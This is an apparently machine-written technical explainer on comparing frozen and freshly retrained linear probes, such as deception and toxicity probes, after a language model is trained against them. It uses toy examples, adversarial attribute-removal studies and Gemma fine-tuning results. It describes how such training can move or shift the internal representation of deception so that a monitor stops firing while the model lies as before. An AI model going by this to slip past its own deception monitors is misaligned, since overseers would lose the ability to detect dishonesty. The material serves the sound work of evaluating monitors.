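# Frozen and freshly retrained probes as tests of what training against a probe has changed

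## What probes measure and how a frozen and a fresh probe can disagree

A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that predicts a labelled property of a text from the internal state of a neural network processing that text. The method developed in natural language processing, where researchers used it to see which linguistic properties they could predict from a model's representations (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). Safety researchers have since fitted probes for deception, dishonesty and harmfulness, hoping to detect them even when they aren't apparent from the model's output. Some have also trained models to lower a probe's score.

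When a probe's score falls after training, researchers can compare two probes to find out what changed inside the model. A frozen probe dates from before training, and researchers apply it to the trained model with the same weights and threshold. They fit a fresh probe from scratch on the trained model's activations. The two probes can disagree, and several quite different internal changes can cause this.

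### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer every token has a vector of numbers, its activation, typically several thousand numbers long. Deception probes usually take their input from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Write *h* for one such vector. A linear probe consists of a weight vector *w* of the same length and a single number *b*, and its score is

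*z* = *w* · *h* + *b*

The probe fires when *z* exceeds a threshold, often zero. The vector *w* is a direction in activation space, and *z* measures how far along that direction an activation lies. Together, *b* and the threshold set the position of the decision boundary.

Probes are kept simple because they are supposed to measure how easily a property can be decoded from the activations. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes the worry that larger classifiers may "learn the task" themselves, so that a high score reflects the probe's own computation rather than anything the model had computed. However, a negative result applies only to the class of probe used. If no linear probe can recover a concept, a nonlinear one still might. "Removal" therefore means only that the class of probes under consideration can no longer recover the concept.

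The deception probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) is a good example of how researchers fit one. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the recipe:

1. Take a short factual statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal.
2. Feed it to the model twice as the model's own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The reply is the same both times.
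3. Record the residual stream at one layer for each token of the reply, leaving out the last five, so that the probe cannot pick up whether the statement turned out true or false.
4. Fit a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to predict which instruction came first.

To judge a new reply, the probe averages its score over the reply's tokens.

The label in this recipe marks whether the prompt asked for deception, which is close to deception but not the same thing. The wording of the prompts also has a large effect. Natarajan and colleagues fitted 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in probe performance, the layer for 2.7% and the statements for 2.5%. So the same model, without any retraining, can yield many different "deception probes".

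### Training against a probe

Training against a probe means changing the model's weights so as to lower the probe's score. The score can enter training as a term in the loss, as a penalty on the reward in reinforcement learning, or as a way of choosing which of two replies to label as the better one. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) takes the first route. The model generates replies, the probe scores every token, and the loss is the average over tokens of

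max(0, 1 + *z*)

The loss for a token is zero when its score is −1 or lower, and above that it rises one for one with the score. The experimenters keep the probe fixed during each update while the gradient passes through it into the model's weights. A second loss term penalises drift from the original model's answers to ordinary requests, which helps preserve general ability.

For a linear probe, the gradient of this loss with respect to an activation is proportional to *w* for every token that still scores above −1. It is the same whether the token belongs to a deceptive reply or an honest one. The loss represents the concept only by a direction and a cut-off. Scores can fall because the model stops producing the unwanted text, or because the activations move along −*w* while the text stays as bad as it was.

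Between updates, experimenters can leave the probe frozen, refit it from its current weights (a continuously updated probe), or discard its weights and retrain it from scratch each time. It is also useful to have a held-out probe, a frozen probe that they fitted before training but never put into the training objective.

### Ranking and firing

A probe's performance comes in two kinds of number, and a lot of confusion follows from swapping one for the other.

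AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Firing rate is the share of examples that score above the probe's fixed threshold. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so subtracting 3 from every score leaves it unchanged but can sharply reduce the firing rate.

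Changing the threshold alone can greatly change a probe's detection rate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies when its threshold was set to flag 1% of honest ones. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) replicated this work and found that the probe's released code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the calibration replies, even though the probe judges each reply by its average score. When the threshold was set on reply averages, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. This correction does not change the probe's direction, so its ranking of replies also stays the same.

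In a second case from the same paper, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to carry out a hidden behaviour and deny it when asked, then fitted a fresh Goldowsky-Dill probe to each. They set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions. Median AUROC fell from 0.91 on lies that the original models told on instruction to 0.75 on the trained models. Median balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates on lies and on honest replies, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The fresh probes still ranked lies above honest replies much of the time, but classification at the chosen threshold was little better than chance. Fitting a new probe does not by itself fix this, because the text used to set the threshold may score quite differently from the text under test.

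A probe's AUROC can also fall below 0.5. Natarajan and colleagues found that the default deception probe scored 0.374 on part of MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict what they otherwise report believing. Jayabahu (2026) points out in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that reversing the sign of a score with AUROC *a* gives 1 − *a*, so a probe well below chance still ranks examples by something related to the label. Here the reversed probe would score 0.626. Only an AUROC near 0.5 means that the score carries no ranking information, and even then other directions may carry some.

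### Four outcomes in two dimensions

The hypothetical example below shows ways that frozen and fresh probes can disagree. Its activations have two numbers instead of thousands, which makes the disagreements easier to see.

In this example, the positives are deceptive replies and the negatives are honest ones. Each class forms a round cloud of points, normally distributed with variance 1 along both axes. The frozen probe has *w* = (1, 0), *b* = 0 and a threshold of 0, so a point's score is just its first coordinate. Before training, the positives centre on (1, 0) and the negatives on (−1, 0).

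A positive's score is then normal with mean 1 and variance 1, so 84% of positives score above zero, as do 16% of negatives. The AUROC is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. The difference between their scores is normal with mean 2 and variance 2, so the AUROC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.921, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. With clouds of this shape, the best linear probe points from one centre towards the other, and its AUROC is Φ(*d*/√2), where *d* is the distance between the centres. We can therefore calculate the fresh probe's AUROC in each case without fitting the probe.

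**Translation.** Training shifts every activation by −3 along the first axis, which moves the class centres to (−2, 0) and (−4, 0). The frozen probe now flags only 2.3% of positives. The classes are still the same distance apart, and both the frozen and the fresh probe have an AUROC of 0.921. The fresh probe keeps the old direction but moves the threshold to −3. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports this kind of shift in its runs with frozen harmfulness probes.

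**Relocation.** The class centres move from (±1, 0) to (0, ±1), so a direction that did not carry the concept before training now does. The two classes overlap completely along the first axis, so the frozen probe's score drops to 0.5. A fresh probe uses the second axis and scores 0.921.

**Suppression along one axis.** Suppose the concept initially lies along both axes, with positives centred at (1, 1) and negatives at (−1, −1). Training then moves the centres to (0, 1) and (0, −1), which removes the separation along the first axis only. The frozen probe scores 0.5 and the fresh probe 0.921.

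**Removal.** Both classes end up centred on (0, 0). In this example the two clouds are then identical, so the frozen and fresh probes both score 0.5 and no classifier could do better.

| Outcome | Class means before | Class means after | Positives firing (frozen probe) | Frozen AUROC | Fresh AUROC | Fresh probe on the original model, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | (±1, 0) | (−2, 0), (−4, 0) | 2.3% | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
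| Relocation | (±1, 0) | (0, ±1) | 50% | 0.5 | 0.921 | 0.5 |
| Suppression along one axis | ±(1, 1) | (0, ±1) | 50% | 0.5 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Removal | (±1, 0) | both (0, 0) | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | uninformative |

The firing rate falls most under translation, the one case in which the frozen probe's ranking doesn't change. The changes can also occur together. With a shift of −2 along the first axis added to relocation, suppression or removal, the frozen probe fires on 2.3% of positives, the same share as under translation. A report that a frozen probe now fires on 2.3% of deceptive replies is therefore compatible with all four outcomes. The frozen AUROC distinguishes translation from the other three, and the fresh AUROC does the same for removal.

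No probe of the trained model can distinguish the two remaining cases, relocation and suppression, because their trained models are identical, with centres at (0, ±1) and the same clouds around them. The cases differ only in where the concept was before training.

In the suppression case, a probe fitted freely to centres at ±(1, 1) would have pointed along the diagonal rather than along (1, 0). It would have scored 0.977 before training and 0.841 after, since half its weight was on the surviving axis. For the frozen probe to fall to 0.5, it must have put no weight on the second axis from the start. That can happen when the text used for fitting varies only one aspect of the concept, and the influence of prompt wording in Natarajan and colleagues' experiments suggests that this is plausible. A partial drop is probably more common.

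### Applying the fresh probe to the original model

Relocation and suppression differ only in the model's state before it was trained against the probe. To tell them apart, researchers can fit the fresh probe on the trained model, then run it unchanged on the original model's activations for the same texts.

In both cases the fresh probe is *w* = (0, 1). Under relocation the original centres were (±1, 0), which are not separated along the second axis, so the fresh probe scores 0.5 on the original model. Under suppression they were ±(1, 1), and the fresh probe scores 0.921, so the direction it found already encoded the concept before training. A held-out probe, fitted before training and tested afterwards, can supply the same evidence. Under suppression, a probe fitted to the second axis would work both before and after training. Under relocation, the original model had no signal on that axis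 for a probe to fit.

The relevant result of this test is the AUROC, because it doesn't depend on the probe's threshold. Under translation, the fresh probe's threshold is −3, so on the original model it would flag 97.7% of honest replies, even though it would still rank them against the deceptive ones as well as before. The test also requires a fresh probe that works. After removal, the fitting procedure returns a direction fitted to noise, which might by chance have an AUROC anywhere from 0.079 to 0.921 on the original model.

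Real results will often fall in between. Suppose training turns the line between the centres by 60 degrees. The frozen probe then scores 0.760 on the trained model, the fresh probe scores 0.760 on the original, and we can conclude little more than that the concept has partly relocated. Some relocation is also possible when the fresh probe scores high on the original model. With a third axis, the concept could go from ±(1, 1, 0) to ±(0, 1, 1), losing one old axis and gaining a new one. The fresh probe would spread its weight over the second and third axes and score 0.841 on the original model, even though half of the direction it uses is new.

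This assumes that the two probes differ only in the model they were fitted on. If the fitting text also differs, they can disagree widely about a model that has not changed. Across ten deception datasets, Natarajan and colleagues' default probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689. Probes they fitted on part of each dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. An experimenter who froze the default probe, trained the model, and then fitted a fresh probe on one of those datasets might see a large gap and attribute it to training. The remedy is to fit the fresh probe with the same labelled text, layer and procedure as the frozen one, and to run that procedure on the original model too, as a baseline.

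### Decoding, use and behaviour

Everything so far concerns whether a concept can be decoded from the activations. Two further questions are easy to mistake for it.

Jayabahu states that recovering information with a linear probe does not show that the model uses it to produce its answer. A direction might track deception perfectly and have no effect on the next word. Testing whether the model uses a direction requires an intervention such as directional ablation, in which researchers remove the activations' component along that direction while the model runs and check whether its behaviour changes. Comparing whole representations with a similarity measure such as centered kernel alignment (CKA) does not answer the question either, because CKA measures how alike two sets of activations are, not what the model does with them.

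The other question is whether the trained model's behaviour changed, for example whether it lies less or complies with fewer harmful requests. Answering it requires judging the model's outputs by a method that does not depend on the probe. Some measures combine behaviour and detection in a single figure. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) studies training in which a lie detector sends suspect replies to a more careful labeller. It reports an "undetected deception rate", the fraction of all replies that are deceptive and that the detector fails to flag at a fixed threshold. The paper notes that a lower rate can mean a more honest model or more detectable lies, and it also reports the AUROC.

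Probe results and the model's behavior can disagree in either direction. After a pure translation, a model may lie exactly as before without the frozen probe detecting it. A model that has stopped lying may still yield a fresh probe with a high AUROC, so a high AUROC does not show that training failed. In the Goldowsky-Dill recipe, the experimenters rather than the model supply the replies used for fitting, along with the instruction to be honest or deceptive. Even a thoroughly honest model could represent which instruction it received, and a fresh probe could detect that.

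## Removing author attributes from tweet classifiers, 2018

A frozen probe can mislead because it stays fixed while the model changes. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed that a probe can mislead even if it is updated as the model trains.

Elazar and Goldberg were concerned with fairness. A system that scores credit applications or CVs should not depend on the author's race, gender or age, but all three leave traces in text. Researchers had proposed adversarial training to remove those traces, and some had reported only the score of the classifier used during training as evidence that it worked. Elazar and Goldberg fitted a second classifier afterwards to check. Their networks were tiny by today's standards and the concepts were facts about authors, so their results are limited evidence about deception probes in large language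 models, but their method of comparing the two classifiers has lasted.

### Encoder, adversary and attacker

The network's encoder is an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a tweet one token at a time and turns it into a vector *h* of 300 numbers. A task classifier with one hidden layer then predicts a label from *h*. The two tasks were to predict whether the tweet's emojis were positive or negative ("sentiment") and whether the tweet mentioned another user ("mention"). Elazar and Goldberg deleted the emojis or the mentions from the text before the encoder read it.

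The adversary is another classifier with one hidden layer, and it predicts the protected attribute from the same *h*. It trains at the same time as the rest of the network. Its own weights change so as to lower its loss, *L*_adv, while the encoder's weights change so as to lower the task loss and raise *L*_adv. With learning rate η, the updates are

adversary: θ_adv ← θ_adv − η ∂*L*_adv/∂θ_adv

encoder: θ_enc ← θ_enc − η (∂*L*_task/∂θ_enc − λ ∂*L*_adv/∂θ_enc)

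where λ sets how heavily the adversary weighs on the encoder.

A gradient reversal layer, which Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) introduced in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, performs both updates in one pass. Placed between the encoder and the adversary, it leaves *h* unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. The reversal affects only the gradient that reaches the encoder, so the adversary trains like any other classifier.

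Elazar and Goldberg call an attribute "leaked" if someone can train a classifier to predict it from *h* with better than chance accuracy, and "guarded" if nobody can. To measure leakage, they recorded the network's vectors after it had finished training and trained a classifier, the "attacker", on them from scratch. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and no access to the tweets or the encoder. In the terms used for language models, the adversary is a continuously updated probe and the attacker is a fresh one, though both are nonlinear here.

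Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018) point out in *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* that an attacker can prove leakage but not guardedness, because an attacker that fails may just be too weak or badly trained.

### What the attacker recovered

The race labels came from a corpus of tweets in African-American and Standard American English. An earlier project had inferred the labels from each author's location and the words used, so "race" here largely means dialect. The age and gender labels came from 436 Twitter users whose profiles annotators had checked by hand. Each dataset had at least 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 development tweets, balanced so that guessing would score 50%.

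A network trained directly to predict the attribute reached 83.9% for race, 67.7% for gender and 64.8% for age. The attacker's results are lower, since its vectors came from encoders trained for something else:

| Task and attribute | Attacker, no adversary | Attacker, after adversarial training | Reported gap between attacker and adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 5.0 |
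| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 9.2 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 8.0 |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 6.9 |

Adversarial training reduced leakage of the author attributes but did not eliminate it. Measured as probe accuracy above 50%, race leakage fell by 59% in the sentiment task and 39% in the mention task, while gender leakage fell by 16% and age leakage by 22%. The adversary's accuracy stayed around 50% in all four settings, which on its own would suggest that the attribute was gone.

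In the text, the adversary's accuracy in the first setting is 49.0% and the attacker's is 56.0%, a gap of 7.0 points, but the gap in the results table is 5.0. The 5.0 was probably calculated with 51.0% for the adversary, because according to a note elsewhere in the paper, accuracies below 50% are as informative as those above it. Either gap is too large to be sampling noise, since the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about half a point with 10,000 tweets.

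Sharing data with the adversary made the attacker's task harder, because the attacker had to learn from vectors that the adversary had helped to strip of author attributes. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker's accuracy for race in the sentiment task rose to 59.7%.

Elazar and Goldberg tested whether the encoder and adversary had overfitted, removing the attribute from the training tweets but not from new ones. They trained attackers on 90% of the training tweets and scored them on the other 10%. If overfitting were the explanation, these attackers should have scored about 50%, but they scored between 58.1% and 64.3%.

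This experiment cannot show whether adversarial training moved the author information elsewhere in the representation or suppressed it along one axis. The encoder trained with an adversary started from random weights rather than from the encoder trained without one, so there is no original model on which to run the new attacker.

### Attempts to strengthen the adversary

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to close the gap. They gave the adversary between 500 and 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, varied λ from 0.5 to 5, and trained the encoder against up to ten adversaries at once, each with a different random start. The table shows the attacker's accuracy under the best version of each remedy.

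| Remedy | Sentiment, race | Mention, gender | Mention, age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversary (300 units, λ = 1) | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Larger adversary | 56.2% (5,000 units) | 55.4% (8,000) | 54.3% (500) |
| Different λ | 56.8% (0.5) | 54.9% (1.5) | 53.2% (5) |
| Several adversaries | 54.8% (5) | 54.1% (5) | 55.7% (5) |

These figures overstate how well the remedies work, because each is the lowest of several runs scored on the same development tweets. No setting worked best in every case, and some made the attribute easier to recover. With an adversary of 5,000 hidden units, the attacker recovered age 60.2% of the time, slightly more often than with no adversary.

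Stronger adversarial training also damaged the main task. At λ = 5 the sentiment classifier never got above 50%, and with ten adversaries the main task could not train. Periodically reinitialising the adversary, training it before its gradient reached the encoder, adding more hidden layers or using dropout did not improve on these methods. Combining the methods did not help either.

The results for race also show that the adversary's accuracy is a poor guide to which encoder leaks least. Of the 13 settings in which the sentiment task trained successfully, λ = 3 brought the adversary closest to chance, within 0.1 points, but leaked the most, with the attacker at 60.2%. The ensemble of five leaked least, although its adversaries were about 2 points from chance. These are individual runs, so the ordering may be partly due to luck.

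Elazar and Goldberg repeated the race experiment with unbalanced data, where one group wrote 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones. The standard adversary reduced leakage from 73.5% to 60.6%. Every larger adversary left more leakage than the standard one, but an ensemble of five adversaries reduced it to 58.6%.

### How an adversary can stay at chance

Chance accuracy means only that the adversary's current weights do not separate the current vectors. The encoder may have removed the author attribute, or it may have moved it to a direction the adversary does not yet use. If it was moved, the adversary adjusts and the encoder moves it again.

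A small made-up example shows that this can go on indefinitely. Let two groups form the same round clouds as in the earlier two-dimensional example, now centred on *m* and −*m*, and let the adversary be a linear classifier with weights *w* and a threshold of zero. The adversary's updates increase *w* · *m*, which measures how well it separates the groups, and the encoder's updates decrease it at the same speed:

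d*w*/d*t* = *m*, d*m*/d*t* = −*w*

If *m* starts at (1, 0) and *w* at (0, 1), then at time *t*

*m* = (cos *t*, −sin *t*), *w* = (sin *t*, cos *t*)

The two vectors rotate together and stay at right angles, so *w* · *m* is always zero and the adversary's accuracy is always 50%. But the groups remain as far apart as ever. If the encoder is stopped at any moment, a new classifier fitted to convergence will point along *m* and classify 84% of cases correctly. From most other starting points, the adversary's accuracy swings above and below 50%.

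In real training, the encoder also has a task to learn and the losses are more complicated. Gradient reversal is supposed to end at a saddle point, where neither side can improve by a small change, and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) states that the updates converge to one. Acuna, Law and colleagues showed in *Domain Adversarial Training* (2022) that gradient descent in this kind of game can violate the optimiser's convergence guarantees.

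The accuracy of Elazar and Goldberg's adversary fluctuated around 50% throughout training, which fits the rotation explanation. But they did not track where the attribute was encoded from one update to the next, so I wouldn't treat rotation as the established cause.

As another possible explanation, Elazar and Goldberg suggest that the encoder received too few updates on rare words to neutralise them. The tweets that attackers repeatedly classified correctly contained rarer words than the rest.

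Reinitialising the adversary is not equivalent to training an attacker, because the encoder keeps changing while the new adversary learns. An equivalent check would need to freeze the encoder until the new classifier converged. The same concern applies to the continuously updated probes since used on language models. Later theoretical work proved that adversarial removal can fail.

### Replications and a reply

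Subramanian and colleagues found a much wider gap in the same year. They trained a text-rewriting model against an adversary that predicted the sentiment of its input. At λ = 1 the adversary's accuracy was 52.75%, but a classifier with the same architecture, trained afterwards, reached 86.1%. Raising λ to 10 lowered these figures only slightly, to 51.89% and 85.2%.

The gap also appears outside language. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, predicted mouse age from gene activity while training against attributes of the samples. The adversary became less accurate, but a logistic regression fitted afterwards still recovered a considerable part of the signal. They suggest that the adversary may have too little capacity, or that the attribute may correlate with the prediction target. Neither explanation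 fits the 2018 tweet experiments well, because the attacker had the same capacity as the adversary and the balanced data removed any correlation between attribute and task label.

Race has remained hard to remove from the tweet corpus. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) used BERT, a larger pretrained language model, in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. They fitted several nonlinear classifiers after erasure and reported the accuracy of the best one. On fine-tuned representations, after the best of the earlier methods they compared, which included an adversarial one, race could still be predicted with accuracy 12 points above chance in the mention task and 13 in the sentiment task. Their own method reduced accuracy to close to chance. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, also judge erasure by classifiers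 fitted afterwards, and cite the 2018 result as a reason not to rely on adversarial training alone.

The most serious challenge to the interpretation of the attacker's results came from *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), in which Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, repeated the age and gender experiments. After adversarial training, the attacker scored 53.5% for age and 53.7% for gender on tweets by held-out authors from the same corpus, both significantly above chance. On other Twitter samples, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts, it scored significantly above chance in only two of eight tests, with 55.1% for age in blogs and 50.7% for gender in one Twitter sample.

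Attackers fitted to encoders trained without an adversary also did badly on the new text. Their accuracy at predicting age fell from 67.9% on the original corpus to about 50–51%. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers had relied on accidental correlations in one sample of tweets, and that their success did not show a general bias in the encoder.

The adversary still missed information that the attacker could recover from the same tweets. Barrett and colleagues describe their findings as orthogonal to the claim that adversarial training sometimes fails to remove bias. But the findings do affect how to interpret a fresh probe's success, because the probe may have found a quirk of the dataset instead of the concept named by the label. Testing it on text from another source helps to tell which. They did not retest race. The race attacker's 59.7% was measured on unseen tweets from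 the same corpus as the training data, so it doesn't show how well that attacker would work on other text.

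## Reducing toxicity with probes in Gemma-3-1B, 2025

Elazar and Goldberg's check, fitting a new classifier after training, works just as well on a language model. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) applied three kinds of probe to the same trained models: frozen probes used in training, held-out probes not used in training, and fresh probes. The fresh probe scored lowest on a model trained without any probe, and it did worse on that model than the held-out probe.

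Wehner and Fritz used Gemma-3-1B, a one-billion-parameter open model from Google. They chose a version without alignment training because the instruction-tuned version rarely gives toxic replies. Each prompt asked the model to respond to a toxic comment from Civil Comments, a large collection of public online comments. A separate classifier, based on the language model RoBERTa, scored each reply from 0 to 1, and replies scoring 0.5 or higher counted as toxic.

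Wehner and Fritz fit a probe by averaging the model's layer-20 activations over the tokens of each reply and training a logistic regression on 500 replies to predict the text classifier's label from these averages.

### Preference labels and penalties

Wehner and Fritz put the probes into training in two ways. The first was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies, one marked as better. For each of 10,000 prompts, the original model wrote five replies. The reply with the lowest probe score became the chosen one, *y*⁺, and the reply with the highest score became the rejected one, *y*⁻. The loss for a pair is

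−log σ( β log[π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)] − β log[π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻)] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, π₀ is the original model's probability, σ is the logistic function and β is 0.1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the chosen reply over the rejected one more than the original model did.

The probe ran once, before training, on the original model's activations, and affected only which reply got which label. Its score does not appear in this formula, so no gradient passes through the probe, and the loss does not directly reward the trained model for changing its activations.

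The second method was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict existing text, here 10,000 Civil Comments. Wehner and Fritz added the probe's output to the usual loss:

*L* = *L*_text + λ *p*, where *p* = σ(*w* · *h̄* + *b*)

Here *h̄* is the average activation over all tokens in a training batch, and λ was 1. The probe stayed frozen while the gradient flowed through it into the model.

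The probe takes an average of the activations over the batch, so the penalty pushes every token's activation equally and in the same direction, whether or not the text is toxic. This favours a translation, in which all activations shift by the same vector, although changes to the model's weights can only approximate one.

The model also cannot lower this penalty by writing more politely, because it is processing comments that other people wrote. The penalty falls only if the model's activations on those comments change, so any drop in the toxicity of its own replies is a side effect.

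### A probe as a reward

A probe can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes this way to reduce hallucinations (false factual claims) in Gemma-3-12B-IT. Two probes found factual claims in the model's answers and flagged those likely to be false. The model then decided whether to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim. Two more probes graded the retractions and corrections. The reward was their scores multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance.

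Prasad and colleagues fed the text written by the model being trained to an unchanged copy of the original model, and ran the reward probes on the copy's activations. The reward therefore depended only on the text, and a change in the trained model's activations could affect it only by changing what the model wrote.

Because the copy never changes, a rise in its probe score must come from a change in the text, not from a translation or relocation inside the trained model. The text may still be no more accurate, since the trained model could learn false phrasings that score well with the copy. Prasad and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro check the claims with web search. The copy's score also gives no information about the concepts in the trained model's activations, so studying those requires running the probe on the trained model.

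In a separate test, Prasad and colleagues ran the frozen reward probes on the trained model. The model generated 32 candidate interventions for each flagged claim, and the probes helped select one. The share of claims successfully corrected or retracted was essentially the same whether the probes were applied to the original model's activations or the trained model's, which suggests that the frozen probes still ranked the candidates usefully. The test was a single run and did not include a freshly retrained probe.

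Goodfire's blog post about the work, *Features as Rewards*, concludes that behaviour was far easier to change than representations. The experiment did not really compare the two, because changing the representations without changing the text would have earned no reward. The headline 58% reduction in hallucinations also depends heavily on keeping the probes in use after training. By Prasad and colleagues' breakdown, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself, and the other 48 came from the interventions and their effect on the text that followed.

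### Toxicity and probe scores after training

The original model gave toxic replies to 23% of 100 test prompts in the DPO experiment. After training:

| DPO labels from | Toxicity rate | Training probes, AUROC | Held-out probes, AUROC | Fresh probes, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 0.11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 0.15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

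Both kinds of label reduced toxicity. The text classifier did better than the probes by three or four replies out of 100, too few to show that it works better. General language ability, measured by how well the model predicted Wikipedia text, was about the same in all three runs.

Wehner and Fritz were surprised that the probes worked better after training with probe labels than after training with the text classifier's labels. They suggest that the model has to distinguish chosen replies from rejected ones, and that training with probe labels therefore favors keeping the features the probe reads. This is possible, since using a direction may be the easiest way to learn labels derived from it. But DPO never scores the trained model's activations, so any pressure to keep those features would be indirect.

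A model also does not obviously have to lose the concept of toxicity to become less toxic. Waldis and colleagues (2026) report correlational and causal evidence that language models generate less toxic text when they strongly encode the toxicity of their input.

Supervised fine-tuning started from a toxicity rate of 22% and raised it, as one would expect from training on toxic comments:

| Supervised fine-tuning | Toxicity rate | Training probes, AUROC | Held-out probes, AUROC | Fresh probes, AUROC |
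|---|---|---|---|---|
| No probe penalty | 0.38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| One probe | 0.35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Ten probes, used in turn | 0.35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The penalty's apparent benefit is three replies out of 100. When Wehner and Fritz repeated two of these conditions for another comparison, fine-tuning without a penalty gave 0.40 instead of 0.38, and ten probes used in turn gave 0.37 instead of 0.35. These differences between runs are almost as large as the penalty's apparent benefit.

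The frozen training probes had an AUROC 0.016 to 0.032 lower with the penalty than without it, while the fresh probes reached at least 0.957 in both penalised runs. So the penalty had at most a small effect on how well the frozen probes ranked replies, and there is no sign of removal. Wehner and Fritz believe that training lowered all the probes' output scores while largely preserving their order, in which case a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy. The shape of the gradient makes this plausible, but testing it would require firing rates from before and after training as well as AUROC.

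They also infer that toxicity remained separable along slightly different directions. A fresh probe with a different weight vector is not enough to support this inference, because their probes trained on different samples of the original model's replies already had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25.

### Why the fresh probe scored 0.770

After DPO with the text classifier, the held-out probes scored 0.866 and the fresh ones only 0.770. Both are linear probes on the same layer, so a fresh probe could have had the same weights as a held-out one. Apart from sampling error, 0.866 is therefore a lower limit on how well a linear probe can recover toxicity from the trained model, and the fresh probes' lower score must come from how they were fitted or tested.

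One possible cause is a shortage of toxic replies. If the fresh probes used the standard 500 replies and toxicity occurred at the measured rates, they had about 55 toxic examples after classifier-based DPO, compared with 70 to 75 after DPO with probe labels and about 115 from the original model.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, measured how such a shortage affects probes. They fitted spam probes on Gemma-2-9B with 1 to 10 positives. Doubling the positives with synthetic examples raised AUROC by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. At that rate, having 55 positives instead of 75 should lower AUROC by about 0.01. The loss may be larger in Gemma-3-1B, because in their experiments probes on smaller models tended to need more positives, and toxicity may be harder to detect than spam. But the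 drop to be explained is much larger, at 0.156 from the one-probe run and 0.222 from the ten-probe run.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Take the round clouds of the earlier two-dimensional example, but in *k* = 1,000 dimensions, and let the probe point from the average of the negatives in its training sample to the average of the positives. With *n*₊ positives and *n*₋ negatives, its AUROC on new data is approximately

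Φ( *d*² / √(2(*d*² + *kv*)) ), where *v* = 1/*n*₊ + 1/*n*₋

and *d* is the true distance between the centres. The term *kv* is the error in the estimated direction, and it grows as positives become scarce. If *d* is set so that a probe with 75 positives out of 500 scores 0.992, a probe with 55 scores 0.988. If a probe with 70 scores 0.926, one with 55 scores 0.912. To get down to 0.770, the number of positives would have to fall to about 3 in the first case and 11 in the second. Too few training positives cannot account for much of the gap unless the fresh probes were fitted on far fewer replies than the others.

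The scarcity of toxic replies is a bigger problem when the probe is tested. If the AUROCs came from the same 100 prompts as the toxicity rates, there were only 11 toxic replies to rank against 89 others. By the usual approximation, the standard errors are then about 0.09 for the AUROC of 0.770 and 0.07 for the AUROC of 0.866. The difference of 0.096 between the two probes could easily be chance, though the errors would partly cancel if both probes were scored on the same replies. Even with 500 test replies, the standard error of the lower AUROC would be about 0.04. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition with one seed and call their results noisy.

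*Intention Collapse* (2026), which fits probes to language models working on reasoning problems, illustrates how large such errors can be. One probe had a perfect AUROC on its training data but only 0.57 on test data. The 95% confidence interval for the test result ran from 0.37 to 0.79, which is consistent with both chance performance and a useful detector.

The remaining toxic replies may also have been harder to classify. In the classifier-based run, the same RoBERTa classifier selected the training pairs and later labelled the replies used to measure AUROC. Training against it may have removed the replies it scored as clearly toxic and left those near its cut-off of 0.5, where the label is close to arbitrary. Both probes would then rank the test replies less well. The fresh probe would be affected more, because its training labels would also be unreliable, while the held-out probe had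 learned from the original model's clearer examples. Comparing the classifier's scores for toxic replies before and after training would test this explanation.

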